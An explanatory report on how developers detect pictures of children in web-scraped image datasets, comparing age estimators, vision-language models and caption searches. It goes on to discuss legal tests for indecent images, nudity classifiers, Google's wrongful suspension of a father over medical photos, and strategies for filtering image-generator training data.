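Developers can't remove a child's picture from a trained model, so those who don't want a model to learn from pictures of children have to find them before training. In a dataset of billions of pictures, this requires software that estimates whether a picture shows a child. Every detector that researchers have tested on varied web pictures misses some children, and those that miss the fewest also flag many pictures without children.

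### How to measure a detector

Two numbers describe how well a detector works:

detection rate = flagged pictures with a child ÷ all pictures with a child

false positive rate = flagged pictures without a child ÷ all pictures without a child

A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, since a program that flagged every picture would detect 100% of the children. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 age estimators in *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*. One correctly classed 98.1% of minors, but it also classed 49.8% of adults as minors.

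To calculate these rates, researchers need pictures for which they already know the right answer. Earlier test collections contained only pictures with visible faces, so Kireev and colleagues also included drawings, partly visible bodies and poor-quality pictures among their 10,000 labelled pictures from CC3M. The two labellers went only by how old people looked and did not look up who they were, so a 17-year-old who looked 20 would count as an adult. They used apparent age because many countries include it in their definition of CSAM.

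After the first 1,000 pictures, the two compared their answers. They corrected disagreements caused by oversights, such as one of them not noticing a child in the background. Other disagreements were differences of opinion about someone's age. If discussion didn't settle these, they marked the picture as a disagreement. They handled the other 9,000 pictures the same way and left the 63 remaining disagreements out of their tests.

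Kireev and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98. This score measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as the maximum:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two labellers left 63 pictures unresolved, so they agreed on 99.4%. If each had labelled a random 17% of the pictures "child", roughly the true share, they would have agreed about 72% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives (0.994 − 0.72) ÷ 0.28, or 0.98. The published score therefore seems to describe agreement after the discussions, and the two probably agreed less often before them.

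### Estimating age from faces and bodies

Detectors usually find each face in a picture, estimate its age, and flag the picture if the youngest estimate is under 18. Kireev and colleagues tested an Amazon service that gives each face an age range. If the range is 15 to 23, a rule that uses the bottom of the range flags the picture, but a rule that uses the midpoint, 19, does not. The bottom-of-range rule found 64.1% of the pictures with a child and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others. The midpoint rule found 61.0% and wrongly flagged 2.5%.

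This method misses pictures in which the service detects no face. The service detected none in 15.5% of the pictures with a child. In some of these, the child had turned away or was too small in the frame, and others were drawings. Even at the highest cut-off age, the service found only 84.5% of the pictures with a child, and it wrongly flagged 72.1% of the pictures without one.

The same service did much better on LAION-Face, where Creţu and colleagues found a detection rate of 86.1% with the midpoint rule. Because LAION-Face consists of images with detectable faces, it leaves out most of the images on which a face detector fails. A developer who tested a detector only on portraits would overestimate how well it works on images from across the web.

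Switching to a different age-estimation program may not help much. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) found that the differences between specialised methods were negligible compared with the effects of image resolution, how the software aligns the face, and how much of the face it uses.

Some age-estimation programs use the body as well as the face. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) notes that this preserves evidence of age when the face is small, turned away or hidden. Ren and colleagues tested 22 specialised estimators, and only MiVOLO, which can use the body, rivalled the best general-purpose models, with an average error of 5.1 years. On LAION-Face, MiVOLO found 59.1% of the pictures with a child whether or not it used the body, but this is a poor test of whether the body helps, because nearly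 every picture in that dataset has a usable face.

### Teenagers near 18

Ren and colleagues found that even the best age-estimation models were typically wrong by 5 to 10 years for children under five. An error of that size matters little when looking for pictures of small children, because a four-year-old judged to be ten years older is still classified as a child. But the same error would classify a 15-year-old as an adult. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* reports that accuracy drops sharply in adolescence, and that models trained mostly on adults estimate children's ages poorly.

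In Ren and colleagues' test, most specialised programs classed 39% to 100% of minors as adults, while general-purpose models did so for 16% to 29%. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of about 104 minors, so the difference between a model at 19.2% and MiVOLO at 21.2% is two pictures.

Programs that sort people into age bands have a further problem, because a band can include both children and adults. Creţu and colleagues counted everyone whom one program placed in its 10 to 19 band as a child, so a 19-year-old whom it placed correctly became a false positive.

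A developer could flag everyone who looks under 25, as some shops do when they ask for proof of age. The trade publication PPC Land reports that in American government tests of this approach, raising the cut-off from 25 to 31 reduced the share of young people whom one program wrongly passed from 2.9% to 0.3%, but increased the share of adults it wrongly challenged from 8.2% to 19.9%. An adult wrongly challenged in a shop can show a passport, but a wrongly flagged picture just disappears from the dataset, and young adults are among the people most often pictured online.

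### Uneven accuracy across groups

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs those tests. It compares results by sex and by region of birth, its indicator of ethnicity. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) also analyses skin type. According to PPC Land, one program judged 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe to be 25 or older, and 84% of those born in West Africa. With a cut-off of 18, the program would miss at least those percentages of the same two groups. In the first round of tests, every program made larger errors for women than for men.

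If a developer used that program to remove pictures of children from a dataset, most pictures of West African boys of that age would remain, and the filter would protect those boys less than any other group of children.

These figures come from visa, immigration, border and police photographs, mostly taken from the front, and region of birth is only a rough guide to skin tone. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the differences between groups were shrinking among the latest programs in May 2026. The size of these differences on web pictures is less clear, because neither Ren and colleagues nor Caetano and colleagues measured detection separately by ethnicity or skin tone.

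### Asking a model about the picture

A vision-language model answers written questions about a picture, so a developer can ask it whether each picture in a dataset contains a child and record the answer. The model doesn't need to see a face, because it can use clues such as a school uniform or a person's posture. Creţu and colleagues tested an open model called LLaVA on the CC3M dataset and found that it detected 87.9% of the pictures with a child and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the others.

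Context can also mislead these models. Caetano and colleagues found that they often reported children in pictures of crowds that had none. With a simple question, one model found 87.0% of the pictures with a child. When the researchers told it to ignore drawings and children whose faces were not visible, it found 14.7%, and its false positive rate rose from 6.2% to 62.1%. Most of the other models handled the longer question, so a developer has to test each model with the exact wording it will use.

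Shrinking a picture before the model receives it can erase small details. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) describes a photograph 8,000 pixels wide that includes a car 20 pixels wide. One service shrinks the photograph until the car is only about 6 pixels wide. A child at the far side of a sports field could be lost in the same way, though most web pictures are much smaller and would be shrunk less.

Models may also recognise the person instead of judging age from the picture. Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues found in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) that vision-language models tend to identify the person and infer the age from memory, which produces large errors when they mistake an ordinary person for someone famous. Ren and colleagues found that these models had their biggest advantage on two collections of celebrity photographs. Those scores may not carry over to family pictures of children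 who aren't famous.

### Captions, and captions with pictures

Software can also look for children in the captions, most simply by searching for words. On CC3M, Creţu and colleagues found that searching for only "child" and "children" picked out 10.6% of the pictures with a child, while a list of 211 words picked out 39.5%. A language model that read each caption and explained its reasoning picked out 58.8%.

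Searching captions can't work much better, because many don't mention the child. Kireev and colleagues found a child in a picture whose caption described only a dead whale on a beach. Caption searches also produce false positives, such as a loft bedroom "with twins", which presumably means twin beds.

Combining the two kinds of evidence helps because they fail on different pictures. Kireev and colleagues flagged a picture if either Amazon's service or a language model reading the caption indicated a child. Among the pictures with a child, the results were:

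| Which detector found the child | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Both | 34.7% |
| Only the face detector | 29.4% |
| Only the caption detector | 11.2% |
| Neither | 24.7% |

Together, the face detector and the caption detector found 75.3% of the pictures of children, compared with 64.1% for the face detector alone. They also wrongly flagged 8.2% of the other pictures, almost the sum of their separate rates of 5.1% for the face detector and 3.3% for the caption detector. The two detectors often found the same children but hardly ever wrongly flagged the same picture, so each detector added to a combination adds nearly all of its false positives.

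### The benchmark of more than 20 methods

Creţu and colleagues ran the widest comparison of detection methods on web pictures, using the labelled pictures from CC3M and LAION-Face. The table shows the method with the highest detection rate for each kind of evidence.

| Dataset | Evidence used | Detection rate | False positive rate | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 7.3 |
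| CC3M | Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% | 0.16 |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 0.17 |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% | 7.0 |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1% | 7.1% | 0.52 |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% | 7.5 |

The difference between 93.9% and 92.4% means little, because the LAION-Face sample included only 237 children, which gives that result a margin of error of about three percentage points.

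In a labelled sample of CC3M containing only pictures of people, the best method flagged about 1,573 of the 1,675 pictures with a child (93.9%) and about 2,892 of the 8,262 without (35.0%). About 65% of these 4,465 flags were wrong. The share is higher across the whole of CC3M because it also includes pictures without people. The method flagged 27.2% of the full dataset, but only about 7% of the pictures show a child, so roughly three in four flags were wrong.

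Much of this waste comes from the word search. The method combined LLaVA with a list of 556 words and flagged a caption even if a listed word appeared only as part of a longer word. "Celebration" contains "brat", for example, so a caption mentioning a celebration could be flagged even if the picture showed no children. Using a slightly different version of LLaVA, Creţu and colleagues compared this search with one that matched only whole words. Matching whole words gave a detection rate of 92.1% and a false positive rate of 15.6%, compared with 94.0% and 32.4% for the looser search. On the labelled pictures, the looser search found about 32 more children but produced nearly 1,400 more false positives, or about 44 for each extra child.

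### Why one study reported 99%

Caetano and colleagues also used a version of LLaVA and reported a detection rate of 99.0%, but on an easier task. They wanted to protect children's privacy, so they did not count drawings as children and told the model to ignore children whose faces were not visible. These exclusions make sense for privacy, because a stranger is unlikely to identify a child from behind, but they make less sense for preventing combination, since a model can learn a child's proportions from a back view or a statue.

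The test pictures were easier too. The researchers searched for posts with words such as "children", "family" and "school", then picked 701 pictures of identifiable children and 663 without children by hand. Creţu and colleagues point out that this leaves out children whose captions contain no such words. The 99.0% was also the best of 72 results on the same 1,364 pictures, from 24 model configurations with three wordings each. That result had a false positive rate of 24.4%.

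When Caetano and colleagues ran the best-performing combination on 100,000 pictures from Open Images, the detection rate fell to 71.7%. Incorrect labels explain some of the drop. Many people labelled "girl" were grown women, so the model was right not to flag them, and some of its apparent false positives were children whom the labellers had missed. The true detection rate on those pictures could be well above 71.7%, but the test provides no evidence that it is as high as 99%.

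### Two billion pictures

The English-language part of LAION-5B contains about 2 billion pictures. If 7% of them show a child, as in CC3M, that is 140 million pictures. A detector that finds 93.9% of these would miss about 8.5 million. It would have to find 99.93% to miss fewer than 100,000.

The real number missed could well be higher, because most web captions contain less information that a detector can use than CC3M's do. False positives would far outnumber the misses. If the method flagged 27.2% of the dataset, as it did with CC3M, it would flag 544 million pictures, and over 400 million of those would not include a child.

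At 0.17 seconds per picture, one processor would need about 11 years to search the dataset, but a thousand working in parallel would finish in four days, using about 94,000 processor-hours in total. Creţu and colleagues estimate that training early Stable Diffusion took tens of thousands of processor-hours, so finding the children could take as much computing as training the model. A large company could afford this, but a university group probably could not.

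Commercial services are harder to speed up, because some limit how fast a customer can send requests. The best method for LAION-Face used two such services and took 7.5 seconds per picture, so checking 2 billion pictures one at a time would take about 475 years. At the benchmark's price of about a tenth of a US cent per picture, this would cost $2.1 million. Ren and colleagues estimate that general-purpose models cost $200 to $1,000 per million pictures, or $400,000 to $2 million for 2 billion.

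The researchers estimated that running the best method on the 34.3 million pictures in LAION-Face would cost $23,400 and take 11,920 days. (At 7.5 seconds per picture, it would take about a quarter of that time, or eight years.) They therefore used a cheaper method, which ran on eight processors for nine days and found 87.3% of the pictures with a child, compared with 92.4% for the best method.

Smaller programs save energy as well as money. Caetano and colleagues measured 11.7 kilowatt-hours per 100,000 pictures for their best model and 0.66 for a simple age estimator. For 2 billion pictures, the best model would use about 233,000 kilowatt-hours and the age estimator about 13,000. But the age estimator found only 85.8% of the children, and Caetano and colleagues judged it too unreliable. A developer could first run a smaller program to filter out pictures without people, which made up 58%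 of CC3M, and use the best model on the rest. Any pictures of children that the first program wrongly filtered out would go unchecked and stay in the dataset.

Human reviewers would make fewer mistakes than any of these detectors but would cost much more. If a reviewer needs five seconds per picture and works 1,800 hours a year, checking 2 billion pictures once would take about 1,500 working years. Having two people check each picture, as Kireev and colleagues did, would take about 3,100 working years and, at $15 an hour, cost $83 million, about 40 times the price of the commercial services. Reviewing only the 544 million flagged pictures would take about 420 working years. This would correct the wrong flags but would not find any of the 8.5 million missed children.

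Human reviewers are more useful for measuring what a detector has missed. If 8.5 million pictures of children remain among the 1.46 billion unflagged ones, a random sample of 10,000 should contain about 59. One person could check that sample in 14 hours, and the count would give an estimate of the total within about a quarter of the true value. A regulator could reasonably ask for this estimate from any developer that claims to have removed pictures of children from its training data.

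Caetano and colleagues warn that someone could use a detector to collect pictures of children from any set of images. A developer that keeps its list of flagged pictures has already made such a collection and needs to protect it. Deleting the list prevents its misuse, but then an auditor cannot check what the filter removed.

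## Telling medical, educational and family pictures from sexual ones

A picture of an unclothed child may come from a clinic, a family album or a crime. Software that detects children or nudity will flag all three. They differ mostly in why someone took the picture, how they framed it and what happened around it, but a developer filtering a web-scraped dataset usually has only the picture, a short caption and a link.

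Suppose a mother takes a close-up of her baby's nappy rash at a nurse's request, and a lecturer later uses it, with her permission, to teach medical students. If a stranger then adds it to a collection of pictures of naked children, nothing in the file changes. The NZ Herald quotes Dave Willner, a former trust and safety worker at several technology companies, as saying that paedophiles collect pictures that parents took innocently.

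Clinical close-ups are harder for software to recognise as non-sexual than bath-time snapshots or teaching diagrams, because good clinical photography removes context. The photographer fills the frame with the affected skin and keeps the background plain so that a doctor can see the rash clearly, which leaves almost no sign of a medical purpose for software to detect. A bath-time snapshot usually shows taps, bubbles or a rubber duck, and a teaching diagram has labels and flat colours.

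### The legal test in the United States

Under American federal law, a picture of a minor is CSAM if it shows "sexually explicit conduct". The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines this as any of several sexual acts, real or simulated, or the "lascivious exhibition of the anus, genitals, or pubic area". Nudity alone doesn't qualify. The definitions contain no exception for doctors or parents, so a clinical photograph is legal only if it isn't lascivious.

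The statute doesn't define "lascivious". The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) relies on dictionary definitions such as "tending to arouse sexual desire". Many courts also use six questions from *United States v. Dost*, a 1986 decision by a federal trial court in California. The table applies these questions to two innocent pictures. The answers are only examples, since a court would judge each picture on its own facts.

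| Question from *Dost* | Close-up of a nappy rash | Bath-time snapshot | Can software judge it from the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the focus on the genital area? | Often yes | Usually no | Mostly |
| Is the setting sexually suggestive? | No | Usually no | Partly |
| Is the pose unnatural or the clothing inappropriate? | Possibly, to show the rash | No | Partly |
| Is the child fully or partly undressed? | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
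| Does the picture suggest sexual willingness? | No | No | Partly |
| Did someone design it to arouse the viewer? | No | No | Rarely |

The medical picture looks more likely to be sexual than the snapshot on the questions that software can answer most easily. A person who knew about the nurse's request would immediately judge it non-sexual on the last question, but the picture doesn't show that request.

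The Department of Justice says that appeals courts generally leave the decision to the common sense of the judge or jury, so courts don't simply count the answers. Most appeals courts have adopted the *Dost* approach, though several have warned against relying on it too heavily, according to The Federal Docket's *United States v. Hillie*. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected it in *Hillie* and required overtly sexual conduct.

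Courts also disagree about how much a person's intentions matter. *United States v. Steen* quotes an earlier ruling that judges must "look at the photograph, rather than the viewer". On that view, a holiday snapshot does not become illegal because a viewer finds it arousing. In November 2025, however, an appeals court considered the photographer's intentions when it upheld the conviction of a man who had secretly filmed a teenager's ordinary bathroom routine. It relied partly on where he had pointed the camera and which images he had kept. One judge agreed with the result but thought that considering the man's state of mind stretched the statute, and suggested that Congress write a clearer one.

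Ordinary family pictures carry less legal risk. In 2008 the Supreme Court gave "a harmless picture of a child in a bathtub" as an example of something the law did not cover. In The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who studies these offences, said the law does not cover medical images either, because people take them for non-sexual reasons. Teaching diagrams have further protection. The federal definition covers computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor, but that category excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Obscenity law may still apply to some of those.

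### The legal test in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 uses a broader word, making it an offence to take, make or share an "indecent" photograph of a child. Parliament did not define "indecent", and juries apply what the courts call recognised standards of propriety.

In *R v Graham-Kerr* (1988), a case about photographs of a boy at a naturist swimming session, the Court of Appeal held that the photographer's motive could not make a photograph indecent. An English jury must therefore judge the photograph itself, whereas many American courts also consider why someone took it.

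An ordinary bath-time or clinical photograph is unlikely to count as indecent. If one did, a doctor or lecturer who possessed it or showed it to students could argue they had a legitimate reason. That defence doesn't cover taking the photograph, but any prosecution under the Act needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

The English test looks easier to automate because it depends less on motive. But software would still have to learn standards of propriety from examples, some of which reasonable people would label differently. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children rather than sexual content partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is so hard to define. Thorn says that what counts as pornography depends heavily on context even in pictures of adults only, and that ignoring the context can worsen discrimination against marginalised groups.

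### How a nudity classifier scores a picture

A nudity classifier, often called a "not safe for work" or NSFW classifier, doesn't apply either country's legal test. Its developers ask people to label many pictures as sexual or not, then train software to reproduce the labels. In a simple version, the software turns a picture into a list of numbers, u, and multiplies each by a learned weight. It adds up the results to get a total, z = w · u + b, where b is another learned number, and converts this into a score:

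score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The score reflects how closely the picture resembles those that people labelled as sexual. A score of 0.88 means an 88% chance that the picture is sexual only if the developers have checked the scores against enough real pictures. Even then, it is not the chance that the picture is illegal.

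LAION made its scores by feeding CLIP's numerical representation of each picture into a small classifier. CLIP is the type of model LAION used to match pictures with captions. This method took little computation, even for billions of pictures, but the classifier could use only the information CLIP had retained. The classifier may also have reproduced the sexualised associations that Wolfe and colleagues found in CLIP-type models, and so have scored some ordinary pictures of women too high.

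A developer then chooses a threshold and removes every picture that scores above it. The scores in this table are invented.

| Picture | Invented score | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult pornography, well lit | 0.98 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Close-up of a nappy rash | 0.74 | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Adult pornography, dim and blurred | 0.62 | Kept | Removed | Removed |
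| Mother breastfeeding | 0.55 | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Chickenpox on a forearm | 0.15 | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Child in a winter coat | 0.01 | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The nappy rash picture scores higher than one of the two pornographic pictures, so a developer who filters by score must either remove the rash picture or keep that pornographic one. Stability AI used LAION's scores to remove sexual pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. It started with a strict threshold of 0.1 but soon loosened it because the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people.

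### Known errors on medical and educational pictures

In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because some of its photographs showed nipples. Instagram's rules allowed nudity for health education, and the company restored the post after its Oversight Board took up the case. In 2023 journalists at the Guardian tested commercial classifiers on a US National Cancer Institute photograph of a clinical breast examination. Microsoft's classifier rated the picture explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity.

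These examples involve adults and can't establish an error rate, but they show that a classifier can fail on pictures made for health education, which should be among the easier medical pictures to recognise.

A filter can wrongly remove photographs of breastfeeding even when its detectors make no mistakes. Suppose a developer removes every picture in which one detector finds a child and another finds nudity. A photograph of a mother breastfeeding may well contain both, so the filter will remove it. More accurate detectors would remove more of these photographs. To keep them, the developer would have to detect whether the child was the person undressed, which is difficult when two bodies overlap.

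Companies that scan users' files have the most experience with pictures of children, but they publish little about their mistakes. In *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, Google vice-president Jasper (2022) describes the company's false positive rate as "incredibly low" but gives no figure. She says that Google's systems recognise harmless scenes, such as a child playing in the bath or the garden, and do not flag them, but she gives no separate results for medical pictures. The overall rate could be very low even if the software wrongly flagged most clinical close-ups, because they make up a tiny share of uploads.

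### The father whose account Google closed

In February 2021 a San Francisco father called Mark noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and painful. He took photographs with his phone to track the problem, and the phone automatically copied them to Google's servers. His wife arranged a consultation for the next morning, by video because it was a weekend during the pandemic. A nurse asked for photographs that the doctor could review beforehand, and Mark's wife sent a few he had already taken.

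Two days later Google disabled his account, citing "harmful content" that might be illegal. He lost his emails, contacts and photographs of his son's first years. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his phone number and couldn't receive the security codes he needed for other accounts. He explained the infection in an appeal, which Google rejected without giving a reason.

Google's AI had flagged the photographs, which hash matching could not have found because they were new. A human moderator would have reviewed them before Google reported Mark to NCMEC. San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in his account, including his searches and location history. Their investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore the account.

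Google later explained to The New York Times that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photographs, and that a further search of the account had turned up a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it was probably of his wife and son one morning. The digital rights organisation EFF criticised Google for examining all his family photographs and for failing to correct the mistake once the facts were clear.

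A weakness in Google's first reason is that swelling does not always come with redness. Redness is also harder to see on dark skin, particularly in a phone photograph taken at night, so reviewers who treat it as evidence of a medical purpose are more likely to misjudge photographs of children with darker skin. Google had consulted paediatricians about the conditions its reviewers might encounter, but a reviewer who can't examine the child may still miss one.

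Kashmir Hill, the reporter who saw the photographs, thought the decision to flag them was understandable. They were explicit, and only the context made them innocent. A father in Houston had almost the same experience that weekend, after a paediatrician asked him for photographs of his son's infection. Police cleared him too once he showed them his messages with the doctor. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* reports, citing Hill, that neither father got his account back, though one recovered some of the data that Google had given to the police.

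In October 2022 Jasper announced that Google would give users more detailed reasons for suspensions and let them submit documents from professionals and the police. Google began giving more specific reasons, but the process still failed at least one family. Jennifer Watkins, an Australian mother, lost her account after her seven-year-old son uploaded a video of his bottom for a dare. Google rejected her appeals for over a month and restored the account the day after The New York Times asked about it. A mother in Colorado whose son had filmed himself dancing naked also got her account back only after the newspaper intervened, four months after losing it.

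These cases may be hard for families to avoid because Google makes so many decisions. It sent NCMEC over a million reports in the first half of 2022, and about 90% of the imagery it reported matched known abuse images. If the same proportion applies to the reports, roughly 100,000 concerned new images. If human reviewers were wrong about 1% of those, a rate assumed here for illustration, they would have wrongly reported about 1,000 cases in six months.

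A company can also flag a file correctly but misjudge the user who uploaded it. Google suspended a developer who had uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to his online storage, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. The dataset did contain CSAM, but he hadn't known that, and he reported it to a child safety organisation. The NZ Herald describes a small sample of Facebook users flagged for sharing inappropriate images of children, more than 75% of whom "did not exhibit malicious intent". Many of the images may still have been illegal, so that figure is not a false positive rate.

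Google's reviewers had Mark's explanation of his photographs and eventually a police report, while a dataset filter would have at most a caption. But removing a picture from a dataset doesn't close anyone's account or start a police investigation, so a developer can tolerate far more mistakes than Google can. This changes if the developer reports every flagged picture to the authorities, as Amazon did with its over-inclusive matches.

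### Why most flags may fall on innocent pictures

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time if it is looking for something rare. Let π be the share of pictures that are CSAM, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct, which Thorn calls precision, is

precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a training dataset contains a billion pictures, of which 1,000 are CSAM. This is an assumption, though it is of the same order as the density of suspected images that Thiel found in LAION-5B. Assume also that a classifier detects 95% of them. It will then find 950, and the number of wrong flags depends on its false positive rate:

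| Assumed false positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 950 | about 10 million | about 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in a million | 950 | about 1,000 | about 49% |

Even if only one in a million innocent pictures were wrongly flagged, half the flags would be wrong. Hash matching largely avoids this problem, but only for known images.

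The classifier will wrongly flag some kinds of innocent pictures more often than others. Suppose that 100,000 of the billion pictures are clinical or family photographs of unclothed children, and that the classifier wrongly flags 30% of these but only one in 10,000 of the other innocent pictures. It would flag 30,000 of the clinical and family photographs and about 100,000 others. Its overall false positive rate would be only 0.013%, even though the dataset would lose 30% of these clinical and family photographs. A developer who reports a false positive rate should therefore give separate rates for medical, breastfeeding and family pictures.

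People could check the roughly 131,000 flags in this example. At 30 seconds each, one reviewer would need around 1,100 hours, or about 27 weeks at 40 hours a week. But some of the pictures would be CSAM, so the reviewer would need psychological support and legal authority to view them. The reviewer would also face the difficulty that Google's staff had with Mark's photographs.

### What medicine and teaching use these pictures for

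Doctors learn to recognise many childhood illnesses by sight. Measles, chickenpox and scarlet fever all cause rashes, and a trainee may have to tell them apart before laboratory results arrive. Some conditions appear mainly under a nappy or clothing, so a medical collection without unclothed children would have few or no examples of them.

The pictures also have to cover different skin tones. Inflammation that looks bright red on pale skin may look purple, brown or grey on dark skin. Medical collections have historically contained far fewer pictures of dark skin, so a filter that removes the same proportion from every group could leave enough examples of a condition on pale skin but almost none on dark skin. If a collection has 1,000 pictures of a rash on pale skin and 20 on dark skin, a filter that wrongly removes 30% of each leaves 700 and 14.

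Anatomy teachers use pictures to show how bodies develop and what normal variation looks like. In child-protection training, doctors and social workers use photographs to learn to tell accidental bruises from inflicted ones and to recognise harmless marks that resemble injuries. Many babies with darker skin have slate-grey birthmarks on the lower back that an untrained person can mistake for bruises. Such a mistake could lead to an investigation of an innocent family, while missing an inflicted injury could leave a child in danger.

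### Whether an image generator needs them

A general image generator doesn't diagnose illnesses, and removing a photograph from its training data leaves the original in the textbook. Medical students should learn from photographs of confirmed cases, because a generator might draw a convincing rash that matches no real disease, and a student would have no way to know. Very few users of a general generator need it to produce an image of an unclothed child for any reason.

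Although these pictures are not sexual, they also increase the risk from combination because they could reduce how much a model has to extrapolate. This makes them harder to justify in a general generator's training data than other pictures of children, particularly if that data also includes adult sexual content.

This argument is convincing for photographs of unclothed children, but not for every medical or educational picture a classifier might flag. A charity might want an illustration of a breastfeeding position, or a clinic might want a picture of a spotty forearm for a chickenpox leaflet. Removing such pictures from the training data would make a generator less useful without doing much to protect children.

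The argument is also weaker for shared datasets, because developers use the same datasets to train models that search, describe and classify pictures, including nudity classifiers. A classifier that has never trained on clinical photographs is more likely to mistake them for pornography, so deleting all such photographs from a dataset may make future filters worse.

A picture's purpose matters much less for removal than for reporting. A developer who has decided to exclude all pictures of unclothed children from a general image generator's training data can remove a picture without knowing whether it is medical or abusive, but needs to know before accusing anyone. It would be sensible to use a low threshold for removal and to report pictures only after a hash match or a trained reviewer has confirmed them.

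### Ways to keep the useful pictures

Hospitals and universities could keep medical photographs in licensed collections under controlled access. Researchers would apply to use them, sign an agreement and work on a secure system that records what they open. Each photograph can carry a diagnosis, the child's age and a record of consent, which web scraping loses. But such collections are small. In a hospital archive of 20,000 photographs, a condition that accounts for one in 10,000 would appear about twice. The patients would also reflect the local population, which may include few children with dark skin. Parents who agreed in 2010 to the use of photographs for teaching did not necessarily agree to AI training, and their children may object as adults.

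Developers could use these collections to train separate medical models. If the training data contains no adult sexual content, the model has little to combine with the clinical pictures. However, many medical models are general models fine-tuned on clinical data. If the general model has learned adult sexual content, only the fine-tuning data is separate. A model trained on a small collection is also more likely to reproduce a patient's photograph. The safest approach would be to train a model from scratch on data without sexual content and keep its weights closed, but this costs more than adapting an existing model, and outside researchers would find the model harder to check.

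For web-scraped data, making exceptions based on the source takes much less work. A developer could list recognised medical journals, hospitals and museums, and keep pictures from those sites even if a nudity classifier flags them. The link provides some of the missing context. But such a list would miss most family pictures, as well as medical pictures copied to other sites. It would also keep photographs that a hospital published without proper consent. A more serious problem for a general image generator is that the clinical pictures would remain in the same training data as any adult sexual content the filter had missed. Source-based exceptions make more sense for datasets used to train classifiers.

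Human review works best as an addition to these methods. A paediatric dermatologist could recognise a condition that a general content moderator would miss, but specialists are expensive, and even they can't tell from a close-up who took it or why. Reviewers should be able to mark a picture as uncertain, so that the developer could leave it out of the training data without reporting anyone.

Synthetic pictures could fill some gaps without exposing another patient. An artist or a computer graphics program could show the same rash on several skin tones, or produce an anatomical diagram for students to label. AI-generated photographs are riskier because the generator must be trained on pictures of real patients, and it is likely to make the most mistakes with rare conditions and dark skin, for which it has the fewest examples. A realistic generated picture of an unclothed child would raise the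 same legal questions as a photograph. For much anatomy teaching, a drawing avoids these problems and shows the relevant structure more clearly.

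## Removing content from the training data and what it does

A model can combine children and sexual content only if it has learned both concepts, so a developer should in principle be able to prevent this by removing either images of children or adult sexual content from the training data. In practice, filters miss some of the images, and a model can learn a good deal from those that remain.

### The options

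The most drastic option is to remove every picture of a person. A model trained on the rest should be unable to draw a child or a naked adult, but it should also be unable to draw a cyclist or a crowd, so few people would want to use it.

A developer could remove images of children from the training data and keep those of adults. The model could still draw adults, but it would be worse at drawing birthday parties, classrooms and other scenes that usually include children. Removing adult sexual content would reduce a general image generator's usefulness less, because most of its users have no need for that content.

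The last option is to keep both pictures of children and sexual content, but in separate datasets. A company might train one model for picture books on data without sexual content, and another for anatomical drawing on data without children. The company would still have to filter one of the two concepts out of each dataset, and any pictures the filters missed would leave both concepts in the same dataset.

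| What the developer removes | What the model loses | What happens to ordinary pictures of children | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | Almost every scene with a person | Most leave the dataset | Few people would use the model |
| Children | Children and scenes that usually include them | Most leave the dataset | Detectors miss some children, especially teenagers |
| Adult sexual content | Nudity, and some art and medical pictures | They stay | People disagree about what counts as sexual |
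| One concept from each dataset | Depends on the dataset | They stay in some datasets | The developer needs both filters and must keep the datasets apart |

If a developer removes only adult sexual content, a photograph of a boy with a pumpkin stays in the training data. Removing the adult content may protect children from being depicted in abusive images, but it does nothing about the boy's privacy or the lack of consent. Removing images of children would help with both problems.

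Even a filter that made no mistakes would leave in pictures similar to those the developer wanted to exclude. A filter that removes images of children leaves in adults of 18 and 19, who look much like 17-year-olds, and a filter that removes pornography may leave in swimwear and classical nudes.

### Early filters

The most drastic option is to remove pictures of people from the training data. Creţu and colleagues report that OpenAI did this with GLIDE, an early image generator, and afterwards could not get the model to produce any images of people, harmful or harmless. They take this as a sign that removing people is enough to prevent direct misuse, but note that the resulting model was far less general than any commercial or open model now available.

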